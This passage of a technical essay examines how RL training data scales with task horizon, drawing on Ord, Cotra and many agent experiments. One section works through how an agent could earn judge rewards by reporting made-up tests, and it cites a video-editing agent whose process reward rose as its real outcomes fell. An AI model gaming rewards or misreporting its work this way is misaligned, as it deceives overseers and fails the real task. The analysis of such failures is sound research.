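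A tenfold increase in training compute raises the score roughly half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so Ord concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in inference takes a 10,000-fold increase in training. The rounded scores imply about 4,000-fold. A later chart shows scores rising from 26% to 88% across o1 and its successor o3 over a 10,000-fold increase in training, which would imply about 7,000-fold. Ord also finds that o3, after ten times as much reinforcement learning, needs about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score. The step from o3 to GPT-5 looks similar, but only if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, which Ord infers from the pattern.

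Ord combines this with estimates of how inference trades off against pretraining, and suggests that reinforcement learning compute would need to grow a millionfold to match the benefit of a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute. Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because developers started from so little. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

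Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve performance on tasks a model can already do, but would treat the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt". The slopes come from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord found a version with relative numbers that confirms the 100-fold range, so the missing numbers matter less than the shortage of data. Nearly all the training evidence comes from one company and one mathematics competition.

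Epoch AI's stronger objection is that better algorithms can change the slope. It cites a study in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, although at much lower compute than o1 or o3. The study appears to be *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which used over 400,000 GPU-hours to compare methods and found that they level off at different scores. The starting model matters too. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover the study, a larger model used a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match a smaller one.

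Two other sets of fitted curves suggest that a universal exchange rate is unlikely. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with better pretraining reached higher scores after reinforcement learning, and the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with total compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that its curves predicted mathematics scores reliably up to about twice the compute used to fit them, with more variation in coding and planning. Ord's millionfold estimate relies on a much larger extrapolation.

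The bit count alone can't explain a shallow slope. If every episode provided a ten-thousandth as much information as the same amount of pretraining compute, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to reach any given score. On a logarithmic compute axis, this shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope. For the slope to fall, the deficit has to grow during training, which happens if episodes get longer. If their length rises in proportion to the number of episodes so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times as many episodes. The slope then halves if the score rises with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

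## Experiments that vary the horizon

In ordinary projects, episode length and compute usually rise together, so training curves can't show the effect of each separately. Separating them requires an experiment that lengthens the horizon while keeping the rest of the task the same. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* reports the first direct test of this kind, in which Hilton, Tang and Schulman trained neural networks to read handwritten digits.

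### Digit recognition with misplaced credit

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of images. At each step a network received a random digit and predicted its label, earning a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The prediction had no effect on which digit came next, so it made sense to credit each reward only to the prediction that earned it.

Hilton and colleagues deliberately made credit assignment worse than that. Their algorithm credited each guess with its own reward and all later ones, discounted by γ per step, and they set

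γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

for values of h from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is zero and each guess gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992, and each guess also gets credit or blame for a long series of rewards that it couldn't have influenced. For large values, h is about twice the discount horizon, 1/(1−γ).

The later rewards add only noise. If each reward has variance v, the reward k steps later contributes γ²ᵏv, and the contributions add up to

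v(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) = vγ²/(1 − γ²) = (v/4)(h + 1/h − 2).

The same expression in h appears in the paper's main theoretical result, which gives the variance of the policy gradient as approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2).

Σ is the noise inherent in the task, and Π is the noise from imperfect credit assignment. Neither depends on h. The second term is zero at h = 1. When h is large, 1/h is negligible, so the variance is a constant plus a term proportional to h.

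Using c times as many samples per update can compensate for c times as much variance, so the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy should also be a constant plus a multiple of h. To check this, Hilton and colleagues trained networks of many sizes for about 34 million steps each and counted the steps each took to reach 99% accuracy on the training images. The counts followed the prediction closely, except at short horizons and in the larger networks. At the shortest horizons, raising h reduced the number of steps, possibly because of poorly chosen training settings such as the learning-rate schedule.

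Changing the horizon mostly did not affect the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Once h is large, a longer horizon therefore multiplies the training requirement by a similar factor for small and large networks. Cotra's formula likewise multiplies the data requirement by H and keeps the exponent α fixed. The measured exponent drifted somewhat at longer horizons, but the larger networks had not trained long enough at those horizons for the measurement to be reliable.

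### How much the fixed part matters

If the number of training steps a task needs is a constant plus a multiple of the horizon h, then it is far from proportional to h when the constant is large. Suppose two tasks each need 1,000 more training steps for every unit of h, but one also needs a fixed 10,000 steps and the other a fixed million.

| h | Steps with a small fixed part | Steps with a large fixed part |
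|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 1.01 million |
| 100 | 110,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 1.01 million | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 10.01 million | 11 million |

Raising h from 10 to 100 makes training 5.5 times as long in the first task but only 9% longer in the second. The part of training length that grows with h exceeds the constant part once h passes the ratio of the constant to the multiplier, which is 10 in the first task and 1,000 in the second.

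The point at which the horizon begins to dominate the data requirement could matter a lot for a forecast that starts from language modelling at one subjective second. If that point were a million seconds, or about 12 days, going from one second to one year would multiply the data by about 33. If data were simply proportional to horizon length, the same change would multiply it by 32 million. Nobody has measured where this point lies for language models. Pretraining may also lower it, since a pretrained model has already learned much of what it would need at any horizon, and the horizon could then account for a larger share of the data it still needs.

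Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on a one-on-one version of Dota 2. To make the best use of compute, a network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota than on the digit task at h = 1. They consider a longer horizon a plausible explanation, but the comparison is weak evidence about the size of the horizon's effect because the two tasks differ in almost every other way. Earlier work had found a 20-fold difference between modelling small images and modelling text, even though neither involves delayed rewards.

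The digit task is very clean, but it lacks most of what makes long tasks hard. An early error can't affect later steps, the network never has to discover a rare successful sequence of actions, and every step gives a reward. Setting γ to zero would also have removed all the extra noise, but that isn't an option when actions have delayed consequences. So the experiment confirms how much noisy credit assignment adds to the data needed, but it doesn't test exploration or compounding errors.

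### Longer puzzles for language models

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks for language-model agents in which the rules and the reasoning stay the same and only the number of actions needed for success changes. They found that a longer horizon alone made reinforcement learning severely unstable. They attribute this to the difficulty of finding successful sequences of actions and of working out which actions led to success or failure.

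According to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, training on longer puzzles collapses suddenly rather than just improving more slowly. If an agent fails on its fiftieth action, the algorithm also penalizes the 49 earlier ones, even if all were correct. When failures are common, this can make the model worse at steps it had already learned.

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the number of decisions between rewards. The first was to combine several actions into one turn, called a macro action. If the model fills three Sudoku cells at once, for example, a puzzle with 30 empty cells takes 10 turns instead of 30. Letting the model decide how many cells to fill worked better than fixing the number. The second was to reward subgoals, such as completing one of the nine smaller squares in the Sudoku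 grid. They report that these changes made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

Macro actions don't change the puzzle or its solution, so their benefit suggests that the number of decisions matters more than the size of the task. Measuring horizon length in subjective seconds could miss this difference. Two agents could do the same hour of work, one in 20 large decisions and the other in 2,000 small ones, and the second might be much harder to train.

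Models trained on shorter puzzles could also solve longer ones. WisPaper reports that a model trained on Sudokus with 20 to 30 empty cells solved some with 45. The difficulty of longer puzzles depends on how accurate each move is. If a single mistake ruins a puzzle, a model that gets 98% of its moves right solves 55% of puzzles with 30 empty cells and 40% of those with 45. At 90% accuracy, it solves only 4% and 1%. Training on short puzzles can therefore prepare a model for longer ones if it makes each move reliable. The models had more trouble with puzzles that required a solving technique they hadn't seen in training, so the transfer was mainly to longer puzzles that used familiar techniques.

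In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used Sudoku, with puzzles that needed at least 5, 10 or 15 moves and a reward only for a complete solution. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B with three algorithms. PPO uses a learned value function to evaluate each move. GRPO compares each attempt's final reward with those of other attempts at the same puzzle. Evolution strategies, as described earlier, score randomly perturbed versions of the model, so the noise in their updates doesn't accumulate over moves. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved after training.

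| Training | 5 moves | 10 moves | 15 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 31.3% | 10.4% |
| PPO | 90.6% | 56.3% | 0% |
| GRPO (better of two runs) | 85.4% | 67.7% | 40.6% |
| Evolution strategies | 89.6% | 62.5% | 53.1% |

PPO did best on the shortest puzzles but failed completely on the longest, which took 15 moves and where its value function never learned to make useful predictions from so few successes. GRPO and evolution strategies still learned at that length, so the failure was specific to PPO. Evolution strategies outperformed GRPO at 15 moves, as the variance argument predicts, but the gap was only four of the 32 test puzzles.

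The falling scores exaggerate how much less the model learned on longer puzzles, because its scores before training were lower on those puzzles too. GRPO removed 60% of the original failures at 5 moves, 53% at 10 and 34% at 15. Evolution strategies removed 71%, 45% and 48%. GRPO's training compute rose from 3.2 × 10¹⁸ to 10.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, slightly more than the threefold increase in the minimum number of moves. Since GRPO used more compute and still removed a smaller share of failures, the compute needed to remove the same share probably grows faster than the horizon.

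Part of the increase may have come from harder moves. A Sudoku with more empty cells gives fewer clues, at least at the start. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model with no training on the task, solved 86%, 50% and 28% of the puzzles as they got longer. If every mistake meant failing the puzzle, its accuracy per move would be 97%, 93% and 92%. Had that accuracy stayed constant, it would still have solved 65% of the longest puzzles. The agents could retry after some errors, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that adding empty cells changes more than the horizon.

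### Learning longer tasks by imitation

Imitation removes the need for exploration and credit assignment, because the training data gives the correct action at every step. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) trained models by imitation on workflows of 4, 8 or 16 table operations, such as sorting rows or selecting columns. At each step the model picked one of two operations and wrote the command for it.

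A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 4-step workflows solved all 20 test workflows of that length, but only 5 of 20 with 8 steps and none with 16. This looks like the opposite of the transfer that Kim and colleagues found, and a strong sign that learning long tasks requires training on long examples.

But the failure depended more on what the display showed than on the number of steps. The normal display showed the contents of every table created so far, so it became more crowded with each step. When Nie and colleagues showed only the tables needed for the next step, the same model solved all 20 of the 8-step workflows and 18 of the 16-step ones. With the full display on 16-step workflows, it picked the right operation only 50.4% of the time after the fourth step, even when all the earlier steps were correct, compared with 50% for guessing between the two operations.

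The shorter display also gave the model a hint about which operation to choose. Adding an explicit hint to the full display helped, but the model still did better with the shorter display, so the hint wasn't the only reason for the improvement. A Sudoku grid, by contrast, has 81 cells however many are empty. This may be why training on short puzzles carried over more easily to long ones, though the two studies also used different training methods and extended the tasks by different amounts.

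Nie and colleagues trained separate models on workflows of 4, 8 and 16 steps. Each model trained on 800 examples of single actions, taken from 200, 100 and 50 complete workflows respectively. The 1.7-billion-parameter models solved 20 of 20 workflows with 4 steps, 20 of 20 with 8 and 17 of 20 with 16, while the 8-billion-parameter models solved all of them. The 16-step workflows therefore needed no more example actions than the 4-step ones to reach similar results, and only a quarter as many complete demonstrations. Under a horizon multiplier, they would have needed about four times as many actions.

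This is the clearest case of a longer task that didn't need more data, and it agrees with the theoretical result that the number of demonstrations needn't grow with the horizon. It is also an easy case, because every step had only two possible answers and the same few operations recurred, so a longer workflow contained little that was new. Longer workflows also had longer prompts, so they used more tokens.

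### Changing how long an agent may act

Developers can also keep the tasks the same and change how many steps an agent may take per attempt. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained web agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The tasks came from WebArena, a set of simulated websites where most tasks need about six steps. They trained the model to imitate only the successful attempts.

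The agent with a limit of 5 learned fastest at first, but got worse with further training and often stopped too early on the test tasks. The agent with a limit of 20 learned much more slowly. Early in training, many of its successful attempts contained pointless actions, such as trying random links, and the algorithm reinforced these along with the useful ones. The agent began to recover after several rounds. The longer limits helped on websites that required a lot of exploration and made little difference on simpler ones.

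A larger experiment used 427 tasks on real websites from the WebVoyager benchmark. The model solved 55.8% of them before training. Training with a limit of 10 steps per attempt raised this to 59.1%, while training with a limit of 30 lowered it to 45.2%. Starting at 10 and increasing the limit to 30 during training gave the best result, 64.8%. So the model could learn from 30-step attempts if it had first learned to use shorter ones well.

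Shortening episodes saves compute on each one, but too low a limit can also remove all the feedback the agent learns from. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, points out that an attempt cut off before the agent gives its final answer can't earn the reward for that answer.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, looked for the step limit beyond which extra steps stop helping. They trained agents with a range of fixed step limits on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. Success rose with the limit up to a point and then levelled off, while longer attempts kept using more resources. They found a similar plateau on a test of calling software functions.

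The method adjusts the limit automatically. It takes the length that 90% of recent successful attempts stayed within, adds a small margin, and moves the current limit part of the way towards that total. Suppose the limit is 50 steps, 90% of successes take 20 steps or fewer, the margin is 5, and each update covers a tenth of the distance. The next limit is 47.5, and after 20 updates it is about 28. In training, the limit settled in the plateau whether it started at 10 or at 50, and the method used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step.

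However, an agent can't succeed in more steps than the limit allows, so we can't tell from its successful attempts whether a much longer strategy would have worked. If the next useful skill needs 20 more steps and the margin is 5, the limit may level off too early. The plateau therefore depends on the tasks and the agent's current abilities. Zhang and colleagues expect it to move as the agent improves, because a more capable agent can solve tasks that take longer.

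Raising the step limit is also different from lengthening the task. Once the limit exceeds what the task needs, the extra steps offer little to learn and can add noise without delaying any important consequence. These experiments are therefore good evidence that wasted steps make training less efficient, but weaker evidence about projects in which every step is necessary.

### Whether more data is enough

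If noise is the only problem with a long horizon, enough data will solve it. Researchers can test this without the difficulty of exploration by using offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour instead of its own attempts. On a simulated task in which a robot arm must move eight cubes, several standard offline methods succeed about 0% of the time even with a billion recorded steps. The SHARSA algorithm, which shortens the horizon in two ways, does far better with the same data.

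The likely reason is that errors build up over a long horizon and more data doesn't average them out. Many of these methods learn the value of each step by making it match the predicted value of the next one, which copies any error backwards. Suppose each copy adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction. Over 1,000 steps the errors add up to 1, the same size as the reward for success. SHARSA updates each prediction using the rewards from several steps at once. If each update covered 50 steps, the same task would take 20 copies and the error would be 0.02. SHARSA also has one part of the agent choose intermediate goals and another work out how to reach them.

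Much more than a billion steps of data might eventually help the standard methods. But the result shows that treating a long horizon as a multiplier on the data required can be wrong. If a method's errors accumulate, a developer could collect many times more data and see almost no improvement, then solve the task by changing the algorithm.

### Proportional growth or a threshold

The experiments give the least support to the idea that the data needed is simply proportional to the horizon. Results from the digit experiment fit a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon, which is close to proportional only when the horizon is long. The imitation experiment found almost no increase in the number of example actions needed as the horizon grew. In reinforcement learning with a single reward at the end, the evidence suggests that the data needed grows faster than proportionally, and training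 sometimes collapses.

A success rate that falls smoothly as tasks get longer can still produce a collapse in training that looks like a threshold. GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each task, gets 99% of its steps right and fails after any mistake. On 100-step tasks, about 97% of the groups contain both successes and failures. On 500-step tasks about 5% do, and on 1,000-step tasks only about one group in 2,900 does. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore see good progress at 100 steps and none at 1,000, even though the chance of success falls smoothly.

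Such a threshold can move, since testing more perturbed models per update or starting with a stronger model could make training succeed at a horizon where it had failed. Zheng and colleagues tried a basic version of evolution strategies on the 15-move Sudokus. With 8 perturbed models per update, their 4-billion-parameter model solved 3% of the puzzles after training, which was worse than before. With 16 it solved 23%, and with 32 it solved 43%. A 9-billion-parameter model reached 30% with only 8.

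The order of training therefore matters for forecasts. If practice on short tasks reduces an agent's error rate per step tenfold, the developer can move on to tasks ten times longer without needing more attempts per success. Total experience then grows in proportion to the horizon, much as Cotra assumed. Starting directly on the longer tasks can take thousands of times as many attempts, as in the earlier calculation of first successes.

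The experiments cover horizons of 1 to 256 steps, whereas Cotra's estimates differ by factors of a thousand to a million. Zheng, Shen and Nie also compared scores after a chosen amount of training, rather than measuring how much data each horizon needed to reach the same score, as Hilton and colleagues did with the digits. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, concludes that there is still no predictive account of how performance declines as tasks get longer, so theory cannot yet replace the missing measurements. Measuring the multiplier for language models would require training them to the same success rate at several widely spaced horizons, with the difficulty of each step held constant, and counting the tokens used.

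## Tests of techniques that shorten feedback

Developers can change the training so that useful feedback arrives sooner, instead of accepting a long horizon and the extra data it requires. In 2020, Cotra listed several ways to do this. A model can imitate records of experts at work. People can reward behaviour that they expect to be useful later, as adults praise small children for doing their homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them. She suggested starting with work whose feedback comes within hours or days, such as a venture capitalist's assessment of a new company.

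Cotra expected these methods to need a lot of infrastructure and know-how, so she thought developers were more likely to shorten effective horizons to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Her forecast omitted this trend, though she wrote that a more accurate version would raise the probability of short horizons over time.

Some techniques reward the model for the result that matters but reduce the experience it needs to learn from that result. Others reward a proxy that is available sooner, which can shorten feedback from months to minutes. However, a biased proxy trains the model to optimize for something other than the result that matters.

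| Technique | Does the real result still set the target? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and distillation | No, the teacher's behaviour does | Someone must already be able to do the task |
| Judging an early result | No | The judge may be biased |
| Rewards for each step | Partly, if the developer also rewards the final result | Marking every step, and possible bias |
| Value functions | Yes, though predictions stand in for it during training | A second model, which may predict badly |
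| Expert iteration | Yes, if the real result selects the best answers | A slow search for every example |
| Lengthening tasks in stages | Yes, by the last stage | Short tasks must teach something useful for long ones |
| Restarting from the middle | Yes | The developer must be able to save and restore the task |
| Splitting attempts, compressing context | Yes | The model loses some of the history |

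### Imitation and distillation

In theory, the number of demonstrations a model needs to learn a task by imitation doesn't have to grow with the task's length. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) tested how much of each demonstration is worth learning from in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained four versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same set of about 59,400 records of a stronger model working at a command line, cutting the records off at a different length for each version. Each version then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

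| Tokens kept per record | Training time | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10 hours | 78 | 24 |
| 8,192 | 22 hours | 97 | 25 |
| 12,288 | 35 hours | 111 | 29 |
| 16,384 | 51 hours | 110 | 26 |

The last two totals are almost equal, but the results on individual tasks differed. Of the 34 tasks that at least one version solved, 11 had more successes with the longest records than with the next longest, and 13 had fewer, for a total of 18 successes gained and 19 lost. The longest records helped when an agent had to watch something fail and then repair it. For example, on a task that involved fixing an old Fortran build, successes rose from three out of eight to seven.

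The same persistence hurt performance on another task. The version trained on 8,192 tokens solved a web-scraping task in all eight attempts, while the version trained on 16,384 solved it in five. The second version often wrote a working script and then broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting problem.

Dang and colleagues think the late parts of a record are harder to learn because the situations in them vary more, so longer records should require more examples. Some of their later runs support this. They continued training the 8,192-token version on longer records that were easy for it to predict. At 12,288 tokens, about 9,800 records gave the best result, and at 16,384 tokens, about 29,400 were needed to do equally well. This is weak evidence for a horizon multiplier because the stated margins of error come from testing the same models repeatedly, not from repeating the training.

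Demonstrations cover only the situations that the teacher got into. On-policy distillation instead has the student attempt the task itself, after which the teacher grades every token the student wrote. *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026) gives the reward for each token as

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 20%, the reward for that token is log 3, or about 1.1. If the teacher's probability is 1% and the student's is 30%, the reward is about −3.4. An attempt of 100,000 tokens therefore gets 100,000 rewards instead of one.

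On-policy distillation is most promising on hard problems, because the teacher can grade a model's attempts even when they all fail, whereas GRPO learns nothing from such a task. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) points out that the developer must run the teacher on every training token, which takes a lot of compute when answers are long. The developer can reduce this compute by grading only the opening of each answer at first and lengthening the graded part as training goes on. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that this made training up to three times as efficient on reasoning tasks.

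The teacher's grades can also become unreliable, because with each odd choice by the student, the context becomes less like what the teacher would have produced. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses this by steering the student's attempts towards the teacher's behaviour. But *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* found that making the student's attempts worse improved distillation, so it isn't clear which attempts a teacher should grade.

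Distillation can't shorten the horizon for the first model to learn a skill, because it needs a teacher that already has the skill. But many students can learn from one teacher, so the long-horizon training doesn't have to be repeated for each. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* describes a distinct advantage in training several specialists by reinforcement learning and then distilling them into one model, though the comparison has to include the compute used to train the specialists.

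### Judging an early result

Cotra expected learned judges to save data because recognizing good work may take far fewer parameters than doing it. A small amount of human feedback could then train a reward model, which could score the agent's work as often as the developer liked.

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to train a 106-billion-parameter agent to reproduce machine learning papers, a task that can take more than 12 hours. For each paper, a language model compared the text with the official code and wrote a rubric, which was a tree of criteria. The judge scored the agent's code against the rubric. If the agent ran out of time, it could still earn a reward for what it had written.

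Liu and colleagues tested their agent on PaperBench but trained it with a different judge from the benchmark's official one, partly to avoid optimizing the agent for the official judge. They compared the two judges on three other models. The official judge gave scores of 13.2, 29.9 and 52.3, and the training judge gave 14.6, 33.6 and 60.7. Both ranked the models in the same order, but the training judge scored them higher, especially the strongest. Raising every attempt's score by the same amount would not harm training, because GRPO subtracts the average reward. It would do harm if the training judge inflated scores for some behaviours more than others, and the average scores of three models can't show whether it does.

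Unfinished work is harder to judge. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tests a rubric judge by having it score one attempt at each of 500 software tasks after every ten steps. The average score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100, although the attempts' eventual outcomes were the same at every step. The judge's cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalizes confident mistakes, rose from 0.76 to 3.51, compared with 0.69 for always answering "50%".

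So the judge became more confident without becoming more accurate. If a developer rewarded each rise in its score, the agent would earn rewards just for continuing. The judge is still useful for comparing attempts stopped at the same step, which is what its designers intended. *Divergent Paths* (2026) uses predictions of success to decide which attempts to stop early, and gives those attempts the predicted reward instead of the real one. This saves computation but makes some of the training depend on the predictor being right.

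### Process rewards and value functions

One way to score each step for a process reward is to run the agent several times from the end of the step and measure how often it succeeds. This is resource-intensive if every continuation has to operate real software. According to Zhang's survey of credit assignment, AgentPRM learns to predict success from the changes between one step and the next, and is reported to be eight times as sample-efficient as the continuation method. Another method, SPRO, removes a step from a solution and measures how much less likely the right answer becomes. Its reported training efficiency is 3.4 times that of GRPO on reasoning problems. This gain is about half an order of magnitude, whereas neighbouring ranges in Cotra's forecast are three orders of magnitude apart.

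Developers usually combine marks for individual steps with the final reward. For example, *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) rewards each step with the final outcome plus the average of several judgements of that step, and reports that this helps on long tasks. More feedback can also lower performance. In *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), adding a model's judgement of whether the reasoning was coherent lowered the average score from 57.58 to 56.29. The paper suggests that the judge had no evidence to check the reasoning against, and that the outcome reward was already informative enough.

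Value functions, or critics, also assess an attempt midway, but they learn to predict the real final reward. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares PPO, which has a critic, with GRPO, which doesn't. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO often caught up or overtook it with larger batches. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up at longer horizons, as expected if the noise in its gradient grows with episode length. Generating attempts took about 80% of GRPO's computing time on terminal tasks, so needing fewer of them can save enough time to offset the time spent on the critic.

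*T1* (2026) reports that GRPO failed on long terminal tasks. The agent solved 46 of 89 test tasks after ten updates and the same number after twenty, so the developers used PPO instead. Two checkpoints ten updates apart are weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible. GRPO needs repeated attempts at the same task to compute its baseline, and long attempts take a lot of compute. PPO can use the same amount of compute on different tasks. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that a fixed baseline like GRPO's can work well for single-turn tasks but becomes inaccurate in long attempts that use tools.

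Critics can fail on long tasks too, as PPO did on the 15-move Sudokus. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to give the critic information that the agent doesn't have, such as test results and the final reward.

A critic can also provide feedback before an episode ends, a technique called bootstrapping. AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), a talk by Ross Taylor and Chengxi Taylor of General Reasoning, explains that if an attempt takes weeks and training continues meanwhile, the model that finishes the attempt is badly out of date. In the speakers' experience, a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable. Bootstrapping avoids the wait by training on the critic's estimate as a proxy until the real result arrives.

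### A ten-hour task with twenty checkpoints

Suppose an agent works on a ten-hour project with 20 half-hour stages. Each stage goes right or wrong independently, and the project succeeds only if all 20 go right. The developer can either wait for the final result or have a judge mark every stage, with each mark correct 90% of the time. If the agent gets 95% of stages right, the project succeeds 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time, and the judge passes

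0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%

of the stages. The table shows how many projects each of two versions of the agent must attempt before the developer can see an improvement at two standard errors.

| Improvement | Final reward only | Judge with 90% accuracy | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, from 95% to 96% | 130,000 | 15,000 | 3,400 |
| Every stage, from 95% to 96% | 270 | 730 | 170 |
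| Every stage, from 70% to 71% | 110,000 | 1,400 | 830 |

When only one stage improves, checkpoints reduce the data needed by a factor of nine, because the developer can ignore the luck in the other 19 stages. If the developer can also start the agent at that stage, each trial takes half an hour instead of ten hours. The comparison then needs about 7,500 hours of work from each version instead of 1.3 million.

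When every stage improves, the imperfect judge requires more data than the final reward. The improvements compound across stages, raising the success rate from 36% to 44%, but they raise the judge's pass rate only from 86% to 86.8%. Checkpoints become valuable again when success is rare, because the final reward is then nearly always zero. An agent that gets 70% of stages right completes only about one project in 1,250.

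These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are random. Suppose instead that the judge passes any stage whose report lists successful tests, including tests the agent made up. If the agent rarely makes up tests at the start of training, the judge could still be 90% accurate on the agent's work at that point. But an agent that only writes reports of made-up tests would pass every stage without completing any projects.

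Adding the final reward to the marks doesn't always prevent this. If a successful project and a passed stage each earn 1 point, the average reward per step is the project success rate plus the pass rate. An honest agent that gets 95% of stages right earns 0.36 + 0.86 = 1.22, while the faker earns 1. At 70%, the honest agent earns 0.66. Under this formula, faking earns more unless the honest agent gets more than about 91.5% of stages right. The incentive to fake is therefore strongest on hard tasks, where checkpoints would otherwise save the most data.

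Something similar happened to a video-editing agent in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026). After 30 updates, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. It went on calling tools to gather evidence and often failed to deliver a result. It ran out of room in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for an agent trained only on outcomes.

Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 fixed the problem. The agent then scored 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 it scored when trained with the outcome reward alone. On a fourth type, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 with the outcome reward alone. The process reward seems to have helped early in training, and the outcome reward then kept the agent working on the real task.

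Other defences combine the marks differently. Zhang describes a method called PURE that values a step by the worst mark still to come instead of the sum of later marks, so an agent can't make up for a bad step with many good-looking ones. This wouldn't stop an agent that had found a way to pass every stage.

The developer can also check some final results. Ten completed projects would probably be enough to notice that the success rate had fallen from 36% to zero, but noticing a fall to 35% would take about 18,000 projects with each version. A developer can therefore catch gross cheating from a few projects, while measuring a small bias may take as much slow feedback as the proxy was supposed to save. *The Horizon Gap* warns that the signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress, so the evaluation could miss the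 bias too.

### Expert iteration

Cotra's idea of building long decisions from short reasoning steps is close to expert iteration. In expert iteration, the model first searches slowly, considering many options and following each one some way ahead. It then trains to produce the best option directly. This improves its quick answers, which gives the next search a better starting point. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a cycle between an expert that improves individual decisions and an apprentice that generalizes them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games this way.

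A robotics study, *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026), illustrates the work involved. In each round, the system searches among 100 candidates to produce demonstrations for 1,000 new problems. The policy and the value network then train for 10,000 steps on the results and some data from earlier rounds. If a policy proposes a good candidate 2% of the time, a set of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one. But the search only improves on the policy if the value network can identify the good candidate.

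*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) extends the method to written explanations. The model explains a position, picks three promising moves and separately explains the position each leads to. It combines these explanations into a better explanation of the original position, which it learns to write directly. The developers discard a new explanation if it recommends a move that is illegal or that is worse according to the chess engine Stockfish.

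Research has no equivalent of Stockfish for choosing between two questions to study. A developer could select research plans by their real results, but that would bring back the long wait for feedback. Selecting whole attempts by their results also keeps any mistakes the successful ones contain. The web agents trained only on their own successes learned pointless actions this way.

### Lengthening tasks in stages

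An agent that can't yet do a task learns little from long attempts at it. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents to research questions using text and images, notes that early attempts often continue long after the agent has gone wrong. It starts training with a low limit on tool use and raises it to 75 turns as the agent improves.

Liu and colleagues did the same with time, training KLong with a limit of two hours, then four, then six. Its average score on PaperBench's 20 papers rose from 55.92 before reinforcement learning to 57.29, 58.65 and finally 62.59, a total gain of 6.67 points. However, each stage added training as well as time, and the ablation has no model trained with a six-hour limit from the start, so it can't show how much the gradual increase contributed. Gains elsewhere were small. KLong solved 314 of the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 304 before reinforcement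 learning.

Dang and colleagues' study has a better control. Training on 16,384-token records from the start gave 110 successful attempts. Training on 8,192 tokens first and then on all the longer records gave 123. Continuing with only the most predictable 75% of the longer records gave 126, and with a random 75% gave 122. So most of the improvement came from the staged schedule, or from the two extra passes through the long records that the staged models received, rather than from choosing the right records.

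Training in stages also saved time. With the most predictable half of the long records, the model had 122 successes after 39 hours of training, compared with 110 after 51 hours without stages. The earlier web-agent experiment is stronger evidence that the order matters, because a fixed limit of 30 steps made the model worse and a gradually rising limit made it better.

### Restarting from the middle

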